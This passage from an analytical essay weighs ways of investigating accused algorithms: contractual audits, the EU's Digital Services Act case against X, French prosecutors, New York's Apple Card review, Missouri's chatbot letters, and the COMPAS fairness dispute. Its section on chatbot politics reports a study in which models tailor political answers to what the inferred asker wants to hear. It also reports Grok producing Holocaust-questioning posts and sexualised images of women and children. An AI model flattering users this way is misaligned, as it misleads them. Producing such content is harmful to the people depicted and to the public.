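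The contract called for fairer alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but did not define how much predictiveness could be lost. If the parties had agreed on a numerical limit in 2020, when nobody knew which models it would favour, they might have avoided the impasse. Upstart declined the recommendation despite its earlier promise. Under the contract, Upstart's refusal released the groups from their promise not to sue and let them end the agreement, but they could not ask a court to enforce it.

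The monitorship ended in March 2024, after four public reports instead of the eight scheduled. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for fairer models whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.9. Even a strong contract, however, did not stop the company from describing a small disparity as no disparity. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) quotes an Upstart executive welcoming the monitor's confirmation that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities", but the monitor had found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, though by less than its threshold for concern.

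### Facebook's opposite accusations

In 2018, civil rights groups said Facebook tolerated hate speech and discrimination against minorities, while conservatives said it suppressed their views. Facebook commissioned an inquiry into each complaint.

Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union executive, led Facebook's civil rights audit with a partner at Relman Colfax, the firm that later monitored Upstart. Murphy spent the first six months interviewing more than 90 civil rights organisations, and their concerns determined what the auditors examined, according to Relman Colfax's *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*. The auditors then reviewed Facebook's policies on elections, hate speech, advertising and other subjects. Algorithmic bias took up about seven pages of the 89-page final report (2020). The auditors also recommended that Facebook collect more data on which groups hate speech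 targets, Fortune (2020) reported. Without that data, the auditors could hardly have measured how well the company protected each group.

Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, led the inquiry into bias against conservatives with the law firm Covington & Burling. His team interviewed 133 conservative politicians, organisations and users, and published a short interim report in August 2019. It sorted their complaints by subject and listed changes Facebook had made. For example, Facebook had relaxed a rule against showing medical tubes in advertisements, which had blocked anti-abortion ads showing premature babies. The report included no test of whether Facebook treated conservative posts differently from others. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who had accused Facebook of bias, called the exercise a smokescreen and asked for an audit with access to the algorithm.

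Interviews are a good way to find out what to test, but neither inquiry went on to measure anything that could have refuted the accusation behind it. Facebook could have tested both accusations with one sample of posts, including some its moderators had removed and some they had left up. Reviewers could have judged which posts broke the rules without seeing the authors' names, then compared their decisions with Facebook's for each group.

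The civil rights auditors were independent enough to criticise their client, calling some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Sheryl Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer, said it would not make every change they wanted. According to the German Marshall Fund, critics returned to many of the same failings when the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal documents in 2021. Murphy wrote that year that the crisis had overshadowed the audit's real achievements.

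The operator paid for all of these inquiries, so payment alone can't explain why the ones at pymetrics and Upstart revealed more about the algorithms. Investigators there had a specific standard and the data to test it, as their contracts provided. Facebook's civil rights auditors were free to publish harsh findings but had no agreed standard for deciding whether the company passed or failed. Five inquiries are too few to show which contract term matters most, and companies that accept strict terms may have less to hide.

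### Audit-washing

Critics dismiss many cooperative audits as audit-washing, a way to get undeserved credit. The German Marshall Fund gives an example from privacy regulation. Google submitted an outside assessment suggesting perfect compliance with its privacy programme for a period when courts ruled against the company over its services. The assessors had measured Google against its own goals, so they could report success without considering whether those goals were adequate.

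Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, make a similar complaint about hiring audits. They object that developers often choose a narrow set of concerns in advance, usually how the algorithm performs across legally protected groups. They want auditors to examine the algorithm's basic assumptions too, such as the idea that a game can reveal who will be good at a job. The pymetrics audit is open to this criticism, since a reader who hears only that the company passed may think the audit endorsed the games.

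Wilson and colleagues reply that an audit needs clear limits to reach any conclusion. Their expertise was in computer science, so they were not qualified to certify psychological tests, and they published a long list of what they had left out. They say they did not test combinations of race and sex because the company, though interested, feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise. They add that outsiders would not have seen the code without the company's cooperation.

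This is a good defence of a narrow audit whose limits are public, but a weaker defence of leaving the most important question to others, who may never take it up. An accused company should at least have to agree on the scope with its accusers, as Upstart did. A contract could also require the company to print the auditor's summary, including what the audit left out, wherever it advertises the result.

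A contract can't help if the operator refuses to sign one. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because companies' lawyers advise against an audit. They fear it will reveal a problem that the company can't fix and can no longer plausibly deny knowing about.

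## The case for public authorities with power to compel

A public authority can investigate an algorithm without the operator's agreement. People who want the state to investigate accused algorithms usually point to the limits of the alternatives. The experiment on X's feed measured a shift in users' opinions but could not show what anyone at the company had done to cause it. Upstart broke its promise to adopt its monitor's recommendations, and nobody could make it comply. An authority with legal powers can order a company to keep its records and let investigators read them, and can fine the company if it refuses.

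The other half of the argument, which should interest operators more, is that a government under the rule of law has to say which law it thinks a company broke, hear the company's reply and defend its decision in court. A campaign group owes a company it investigates very little, apart from not defaming it.

One objection is that governments have political interests, and politicians are often the subject of the disputed posts and answers. X raised it in France, and critics of Missouri's attorney general raised it about his demands to AI companies.

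### What the Digital Services Act allows

The European Union's Digital Services Act has the widest set of such powers. Its strictest rules cover platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them. Each of these platforms must assess every year whether its service, including its recommender system, creates "systemic risks" to areas such as elections, fundamental rights and children, and must reduce the risks it finds. The act does not ban biased ranking, but even a platform with a neutral feed could break the law by never assessing these risks.

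The Commission usually begins with a request for information. A company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the Commission issues a formal decision instead, the company must answer or risk a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also order a company to preserve documents, interview people who agree to talk, and inspect its offices, where staff must explain how the algorithms work. It can appoint outside experts to help. The maximum fine for breaching the act's main duties is 6% of turnover.

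Two other provisions bring in people from outside government. Article 37 makes each large platform pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must reach an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform then has a month to say how it will follow the recommendations, or why it won't.

Article 40 lets researchers who meet certain conditions collect data that is already public on a platform. "Vetted" researchers can also apply to a national regulator, rather than to the company, for internal data to study systemic risks. They must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't hold the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.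 This is a sensible compromise because a company can protect a real secret without vetoing the study.

These rules still rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. She argues that X had to include it, and asks how useful self-assessments can be if a platform decides which of its services they cover.

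### The Commission's case against X

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it asked for internal documents about the recommender system and any recent changes to it, due by 15 February. It also ordered X to keep records of future changes to the algorithm until the end of the year, and requested access to technical interfaces that would let its staff study moderation and how accounts go viral, according to CDE Almería's *Commission directs additional investigative measures to X in ongoing Digital Services Act*. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* that one of the Commission's questions was whether X gave certain accounts extra prominence.

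The preservation order is probably the best example of a power only a public authority has. Outsiders can measure a feed this month, but not last year's unless somebody recorded it at the time. X has since announced a switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. Without the company's records, an investigator would now be testing a different system from the one people complained about.

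On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the act. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, lists three grounds: X sold blue checkmarks that looked like proof of identity, its archive of advertisements was incomplete and hard to search, and it failed to give researchers effective access to public data. None of these is a finding that X's algorithm favours anyone, but the third is relevant here because the obstacles X put in researchers' way had undermined research into several systemic risks, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

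X, its parent company X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk filed separate appeals in February 2026, as heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reported. The parent company makes eight arguments, published in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). The most relevant is that the Commission never properly notified the company of the objections, relied on undisclosed evidence, and refused full access to the file. The court will have to decide whether this is true. If so, it is serious, because a company can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen.

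X also says the investigation suggests "prosecutorial bias". ADF International, an advocacy group that supports the appeal, objects in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026) that the Commission acts as regulator, prosecutor and judge. It also notes that Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, publicly told Twitter, "You can run but you can't hide", after the company left a voluntary code on disinformation. Operators are right to dislike such remarks from the official in charge, but Breton had left office more than a year before the fine, and the Commission has pursued other companies under the same act. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok over a similar problem with TikTok's advertising archive, so X could perhaps have settled that part of the case.

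In September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on X's side. Its reasons concern who should pay and how far EU law reaches (US Department of Justice, 2026, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*). The Commission held Musk and his companies jointly liable, and treated the businesses he controls as a possible basis for calculating the fine. The choice of basis could matter a great deal in later cases. If X earned €2.5 billion a year and all of Musk's companies together earned €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €150 million based on X alone and €6 billion based on all the companies. The Commission replied that it was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs*).

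While the appeals continued, X agreed to process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free, and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping that data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, after which an outside auditor will check the results. The board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient because it considered the audit arrangements too weak. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points, which suggests that it was not trying to punish X as severely as possible. A sceptic might answer that it was giving way to American pressure.

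The inquiry into the algorithm has moved more slowly. In January 2026, more than two years after it began, the Commission extended its inquiry into the recommender system and opened another into Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Grok investigation was still open in early December, according to Vergnolle. The Commission can apply the law to recommender systems. In November 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services*). But that finding concerned harm to users, and political favouritism would be much harder to prove.

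### The French investigation

The French case began with two complaints on 12 January 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, complained that X had reduced the diversity of views on the platform, that nobody could tell why it changed its algorithm, and that Musk intervened personally. A cybersecurity director in the French civil service claimed in the other complaint that a major change to the algorithm had produced a surge of hateful posts intended to skew democratic debate.

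In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor stepped up the inquiry into X. The suspected offences were fraudulently extracting data and distorting the operation of a data-processing system, as an organised group. Lawmakers wrote the second offence mainly with hackers in mind. X can reasonably argue that the charge stretches the law, because it is not obvious that a company can "distort" its own system by changing how it ranks posts. To prove the offence, investigators would need evidence of what changed, when, and on whose orders, not just a measured tilt in the feed.

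On 19 July the prosecutors sent X a formal request. X said they had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all user posts. The prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm. These statements can't both be right, and publishing the request would have shown what the prosecutors asked for without revealing anything about the algorithm.

X refused. It said the prosecutors wanted two researchers, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, to analyse the material, and accused both of "open hostility". X had grounds to be wary of Chavalarias, who had led a campaign encouraging people to leave the platform, though whether critics may serve as experts is a separate question. The objection to Panahi looks much weaker. He denied any involvement and told Reuters that someone had named him by mistake because he had worked with Chavalarias, ThePrint reported. X stood by its statement,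 and Chavalarias did not respond to Reuters.

X also objected to the seriousness of the charges. Because the alleged offences involved an organised group, police could tap employees' phones, and a conviction could bring up to ten years in prison. These are alarming powers to use in a dispute over ranking. But the prosecutors had offered to keep the material confidential, and refusing a judicial request can itself be an offence in France. X's refusal would have been easier to defend if it had proposed other experts or a narrower way to inspect the code, but it does not appear to have done so.

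The case then grew, mostly because of Grok. In November 2025 prosecutors began to examine French-language posts in which the chatbot questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. In January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes, after users prompted Grok to produce many sexualised images of women and children. On 3 February they searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk and the former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. X denied any wrongdoing and called the search staged. Musk called it a "political attack" and, according to Reuters, did not attend his interview.

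On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge. The list of suspected offences now has little to do with the original complaints. Only one, distorting the operation of a data-processing system, covers the alleged manipulation of the algorithm. Others concern child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes, Holocaust denial, personal data and private correspondence. The evidence about Grok is much stronger, since anyone could see the images, but it doesn't show whether X biased its feed in 2025. A conviction over the deepfakes would therefore not prove the algorithm charge, though some people will probably treat it as proof, and an acquittal on the algorithm charge would not be a defence to the charges over Grok.

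Handing the case to investigating judges answers part of X's complaint, because these judges are independent and must look for evidence on both sides. French prosecutors belong to a hierarchy under the justice minister, although since 2013 the minister has not been allowed to give them instructions in individual cases. The prosecutors have asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which would give the accused access to the file and the right to request further inquiries.

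One later event helps X's argument. In a book about her work, Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, called for Musk to face formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). The book, *Cybercombattante*, is due out on 2 September 2026. Her office had already made the same request officially, and the judges will decide. Still, a prosecutor who publishes a book about her struggle with a suspect while the case is open makes it harder for his supporters to trust the result.

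### How New York cleared the Apple Card

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said something similar had happened to him and his wife. Customer service staff could not explain the difference. Within days New York's Department of Financial Services announced an investigation of the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs. A department spokesman said that an algorithm that discriminated against women would break state law, intentionally or not.

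The department questioned the bank and Apple, interviewed customers who had complained, and analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, and that men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar results. In the individual cases the department examined, the bank could give ordinary reasons for its decisions, such as income, debt, credit scores and missed payments.

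The department also explained why couples had been surprised. An authorised user on a spouse's credit card may assume that they share a credit record, but a lender assesses each applicant separately. Hansson could not have checked this himself, because the bank had no duty to show him other applicants' records.

The acquittal is fairly convincing, partly because the department had sounded ready to find against the bank. The department also criticised the card's poor customer service and lack of transparency. However, it already supervised the bank that included Goldman's card business, so a suspicious reader might think it had some interest in finding nothing wrong.

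A stronger criticism is that the department's standard can remove the mechanism in dispute, as can comparing job applicants with identical employment records. If women have shorter credit histories because the family's accounts were in their husbands' names, the resulting gap in credit limits counts as legitimate under that standard. Liz O'Sullivan, who works on algorithmic fairness, argued in TechCrunch that the case showed how far American discrimination law lags behind research on measuring fairness. The department's superintendent, Linda Lacewell, partly agreed, and said the inquiry was a reminder that unequal access to credit had persisted for decades.

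So the department answered the legal question, which is narrower than the one many people had in mind. It did not address other problems with the card. In 2024 a federal regulator ordered Apple and Goldman to pay more than $89 million over mishandled disputes and misleading marketing of the card.

### Missouri and the chatbots

In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots. Someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and several had put Donald Trump last. Bailey argued that the companies promised the public unbiased facts but did not deliver them, which might break the state's consumer protection law. He demanded internal documents about any deliberate effort to shape the answers and suggested that the companies could lose their federal immunity from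 lawsuits over content that other people post.

A company that advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly instructing it to disparage one politician would be deceiving its customers, and only internal records could prove the deception. French prosecutors want X's records for much the same reason.

Bailey's evidence was very weak, however. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, so there is no correct answer to check the chatbots' answers against. A chatbot can also give different answers when asked the same question again. For a fair test, Bailey would have needed to ask many questions about politicians of both parties, repeat each one, and state beforehand what pattern would count as bias. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft's chatbot had declined to produce a ranking, yet Bailey sent Microsoft a letter too.

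Bailey's letters also called the answers misleading before the companies had produced any documents. As an elected official in Missouri, he both made the complaint and investigated it, whereas in France other people investigated a politician's complaint. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI a few weeks later.

The companies might also have had a constitutional defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. That case was about social media, and courts have not settled how far it protects a chatbot's answers. Anyone who approves of the French inquiry and is appalled by Missouri's, or the reverse, has reason to check how much of that reaction depends on who stood to gain.

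### What an accused operator can ask for

An accused operator can reasonably ask for five things.

The accused company should know the accusation in enough detail to be able to disprove it. New York did this best, because data can refute the claim that "women receive lower limits than similar men". The French prosecutors named the suspected offences but have not said publicly which change to the algorithm they mean. They may have good reason to keep this quiet early on, since a suspect could destroy evidence, but that reason weakens once the records are secure.

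The operator should be able to challenge an expert before the work begins. During a French preliminary inquiry, a suspect has little say over whom the police consult. Once a judge is in charge, the parties normally have ten days after an expert is appointed to ask for changes to the expert's instructions or for a second expert of their choice. X objected in July 2025, during the preliminary inquiry, when it had the least say under French law. A similar right from the start would have delayed prosecutors by ten days. In return, an operator that rejects an expert should have to name someone it would accept.

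Confidentiality is the easiest protection to grant. Source code can help competitors and people who want to manipulate the ranking, and users' messages deserve protection whatever the company has done. Officials should also have a duty of confidentiality, including in interviews and books.

The operator also needs a chance to answer before the authority decides. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company may then examine the file and reply in writing, as Meta can now do over scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The appeal by X's parent company is about whether the Commission gave it that chance in practice.

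Finally, a court should be able to overrule the investigators. This matters most when the investigator has a political motive. Texas's attorney general demanded records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after it reported that X had placed advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. A federal judge blocked the demand in 2024 as probable retaliation, and an appeals court agreed in 2025. Outside investigators such as Media Matters need this protection as much as companies do. But courts can cause delay. In June 2026 Musk was asking Ireland's High Court to halt an inquiry by the national media regulator into how X handles complaints, according to The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026). In such a case, a judge could let the authority keep collecting evidence but forbid it to publish a finding until the court has ruled.

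| Protection | Commission and X | France and X | New York and the Apple Card | Missouri and the AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated allegation | Yes, by article of the act | Offences named, but not the suspected change | Yes, and testable | Yes, but based on one question of opinion |
| Challenge to experts | Mainly through the reply or an appeal | Little at first, more under the judges | No public dispute arose | No experts named |
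| Confidentiality | Required by law | Secure channel offered | Applicants' data stayed private | Unclear |
| Chance to answer | Yes, though the parent company disputes it | Interviews offered in April 2026 | Yes, including on individual cases | Only after the attorney general had stated his view |
| Court review | Appeals pending | Judges in charge since May 2026 | Available, but the bank had nothing to appeal | Available if the state enforced its demands |

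These protections take time. New York cleared the bank within 16 months of announcing its review. Sixteen months after the two French complaints, the case had only just reached the investigating judges. X's refusal caused some of that delay, but a user who wanted to know before the next election whether the feed was biased would have had to vote without an answer.

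## The case that no measure of bias is neutral

An investigator who gets the data through permission, a contract or a court order still has to decide what to measure. People who hold the fourth view think this decision takes a side, because people disagree about what a fair system would do and each common measure of bias assumes one of the answers. Chouldechova wrote in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". On this view, an investigator who picks a measure without defending it has already settled part of the dispute, however independent they are.

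The best evidence for this view is the dispute over COMPAS, in which both sides used the same data and did the arithmetic correctly.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and checked which defendants police had arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

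Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as lower risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Of the Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63% reoffended, compared with 59% of the white ones. ProPublica's tables contain the same figures, but ProPublica had focused on how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged.

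ProPublica's measure matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged. Northpointe's matters to a judge, who can't know who will reoffend and has only the score. If a score meant less for one race, judges would have a reason to discount it for that race. Neither side invented its measure for this dispute. ProPublica took its comparison from a 2006 study of a different risk score, and psychologists have long judged tests by a standard closely related to Northpointe's.

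Some critics instead disputed details of ProPublica's analysis. They thought ProPublica should have counted only higher scores as a flag, but Chouldechova found a large difference in errors at their preferred cut-off too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the share of flagged people who reoffended, which is Northpointe's measure, but hardly changed the error rates behind ProPublica's accusation.

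Both measures also treat an arrest as proof of reoffending. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, both measures will be wrong, and choosing one over the other won't correct the error.

### Why both sides were right

A hypothetical tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants. In one group 500 people will reoffend, and in the other 200 will. The tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 75% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

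| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Everyone the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 75% | 75% |
| Non-reoffenders the tool wrongly flags | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in the other group, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica complained about.

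Suppose the tool's maker responds by wrongly flagging 20% of non-reoffenders in group B as well. The tool now flags 160 of them along with the same 120 reoffenders, so only 43% of the people it flags in group B reoffend. This makes the error rates equal, but a flagged person in group B is now much less likely to reoffend than a flagged person in group A.

Chouldechova gives the general formula. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, known as its base rate. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR (the false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. Then:

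FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 20%, for group A and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 5%, for group B. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, their false positive rates and false negative rates can't both be equal.

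In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions. Among people with a score of 70%, for example, about 70% should reoffend in each group. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The proof applies to any method of producing the scores, including a human judge's estimates of risk.

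Adding more measures makes agreement harder. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven common ones and found that no more than three could generally hold together.

### When the conflict disappears

Equal base rates and perfect prediction are both rare. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that a suitable rule could also satisfy both sides' standards, because people may change their behaviour in response to it. This could help someone designing a new system, but an investigator usually has to judge decisions an operator has already made.

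The conflict is also much milder if the measures only have to be roughly equal across groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed the groups to differ by up to five percentage points on each of the three quantities in Chouldechova's formula other than the base rate. Many combinations became possible, as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points. In employment data from New York, where base rates ranged from 42% to 50% across racial groups, they could meet all three limits however many people they selected. In results from a Ukrainian school exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, they could not meet all three limits at any number selected.

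These experiments are somewhat optimistic, because Bell and colleagues searched for fair selections using data that included the outcomes. They showed that such selections exist, but not that a program could find them without knowing the outcomes.

Still, an operator can't use the theorem to excuse every disparity, however large. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose COMPAS had matched its overall averages in both groups for the share of reoffenders it caught and the share of its flags that were correct. The formula shows that it would have wrongly flagged about 42% of Black non-reoffenders and 26% of white ones. Unequal base rates explain roughly three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS caught 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

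Chouldechova later reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The share of flagged people who reoffended stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose to 69% for Black defendants. To get equal outcomes, she said, "You would have to treat people differently." Someone has to judge whether a ten-point gap in reoffending rates among flagged people is better or worse than the gap in wrongful flags, because that can't be determined from the data.

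Even if base rates were equal, an investigator could not certify a system as fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a system can pass any finite list of fairness measures and still fail another. Each measure compares the groups in one respect, so if the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal the difference. But under the theorem, every difference in the data counts as potential unfairness, even one that nobody would object to. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust the words "certified fair", but it gives little reason to think that a particular system is biased.

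Because there are so many measures, either side can also choose the one that gives the result it wants. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, call Northpointe's defence "arguably" the most famous case of this, but add that they can't say either side did it deliberately.

### The politics of chatbots

The choice of measure matters even more when a chatbot is accused of political slant, because nobody has a record of what a politically neutral chatbot would say. Investigators can at least compare a risk score with later arrests.

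Researchers usually test a chatbot for political bias by giving it a questionnaire written for people and making it choose between fixed answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three such questionnaires to six leading models, and all six leaned left on all three. On 500 questions that sharply divide Americans, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. That figure fell to 14–43% when the researchers added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

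The models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. When the researchers gave no identity and asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. They usually guessed that the questioner was a researcher, a pollster or an academic. An operator can fairly object that the questionnaire partly measures how its chatbot treats academics, but an accuser can reply that the chatbot may still lean left for everyone who doesn't mention their politics.

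A questionnaire can also give different results in different languages or on different runs. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that a single run of the popular Political Compass test did not reliably measure a model's position.

Models' measured political leanings change again when they face real decisions instead of abstract questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire designed for Swiss voters. They generally agreed most with left-wing parties, yet on a map of politicians' overall positions, the average model was nearest to two centrist parties. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the official summaries. On the questionnaire, these eight had agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On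 the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 percentage points more often than with the Social Democrats.

Two of the models, Grok and Mistral, voted against most of the 48 proposals. Grok supported three and Mistral eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Testing either model on only a few proposals from one party could have made it look partisan.

The referendums are not a perfect test either. GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 98% of the votes, which suggests that it had learned some of the results in training. Part of the shift may also have come from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no choice.

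Most people don't give chatbots questionnaires or ballot papers. A forced choice "matches almost no actual deployment", according to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026). *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both multiple choice, which makes results easy to compare, and open text, which is closer to ordinary use.

Models can still show a political slant when they are tested on open-ended writing. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that when Röttger and colleagues asked chatbots to write about debated issues in 2025, the results aligned more closely with Democrats than with Republicans. But someone has to rate the text for slant. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three AI judges and three human volunteers rated the same 100 answers. The correlation between the AI judges' average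 ratings and the volunteers' was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is high enough to show which way a large set of answers leans, but too low to establish that any single answer is biased.

Users can also do the rating. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a study in which people perceived a left-wing slant in many models' answers and said they preferred more neutral ones. Users' opinions deserve weight because users are the people a slanted chatbot might influence. But their ratings also reflect their politics. If supporters of one party reject a well-established fact, an accurate answer will look slanted to them.

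Developers also publish their own tests for political bias. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs of requests written from opposing political perspectives. OpenAI said in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. Both figures are self-reported, and they are not comparable because Anthropic tested only political requests, while OpenAI's figure covers ordinary use, most of which has nothing to do with politics. Both companies used AI models as graders.

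In most of the independent tests, chatbots lean left by default on American questions. The results differ on how far they lean and for which users, so one test's score can't support a general claim about a chatbot's politics.

### Three ways to choose a measure

If an operator is accused of breaking a law, the investigator can take the measure of bias from that law. This is fair to the operator, which could have read the law beforehand, and it stops the investigator from choosing a measure to suit the result. It works best where the law is specific. For example, some rules on hiring or admissions call for similar selection rates, and New York's financial regulator compared Apple Card applicants with similar credit records.

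Many laws don't specify a measure, though. In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis argued that a judge's use of his COMPAS score in sentencing violated his right to due process. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016 and mentioned the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, as The Washington Post (2016) noted. Because his claim was about due process, the court could require warnings about the score's limits without deciding which side had the right standard of fairness. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017, according to Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*. There is even less legal guidance on chatbots. Missouri's attorney general relied on a ban on deceiving consumers, which doesn't define a neutral answer. Even when a law does specify a measure, the ethical question remains open, as it did after the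 Apple Card inquiry.

Affected people and the operator could also argue over the measure before anyone runs a test. Bell and colleagues think that choosing a measure requires serious conversations with the people an algorithm affects. One precedent is the American civil rights surveys of the early 1950s, which residents organised and carried out with training from researchers. According to Vecchione and colleagues, supporters of these surveys believed that taking part made people trust the results more.

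Such an argument can make progress if it focuses on how the system's decisions affect people. If a high risk score keeps someone in jail, mistakes do the most harm to the people it wrongly flags, which favours ProPublica's measure. If a high score gets someone extra support, the people it misses lose out, so the investigator should compare false negative rates. The parties can also set a limit for each gap and use the base rates to check whether any system could meet all the limits at once.

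The parties may still fail to agree. Defendants, victims of crime and taxpayers want different things from a risk score, and it is unclear who should speak for each group. The parties may also be able to guess the result, since anyone who knew the base rates in Broward County could have predicted which measure would make COMPAS look worse. If talks fail, the investigator can report every measure the parties proposed and explain which one the finding relies on, but choosing that measure will still be a value judgment.

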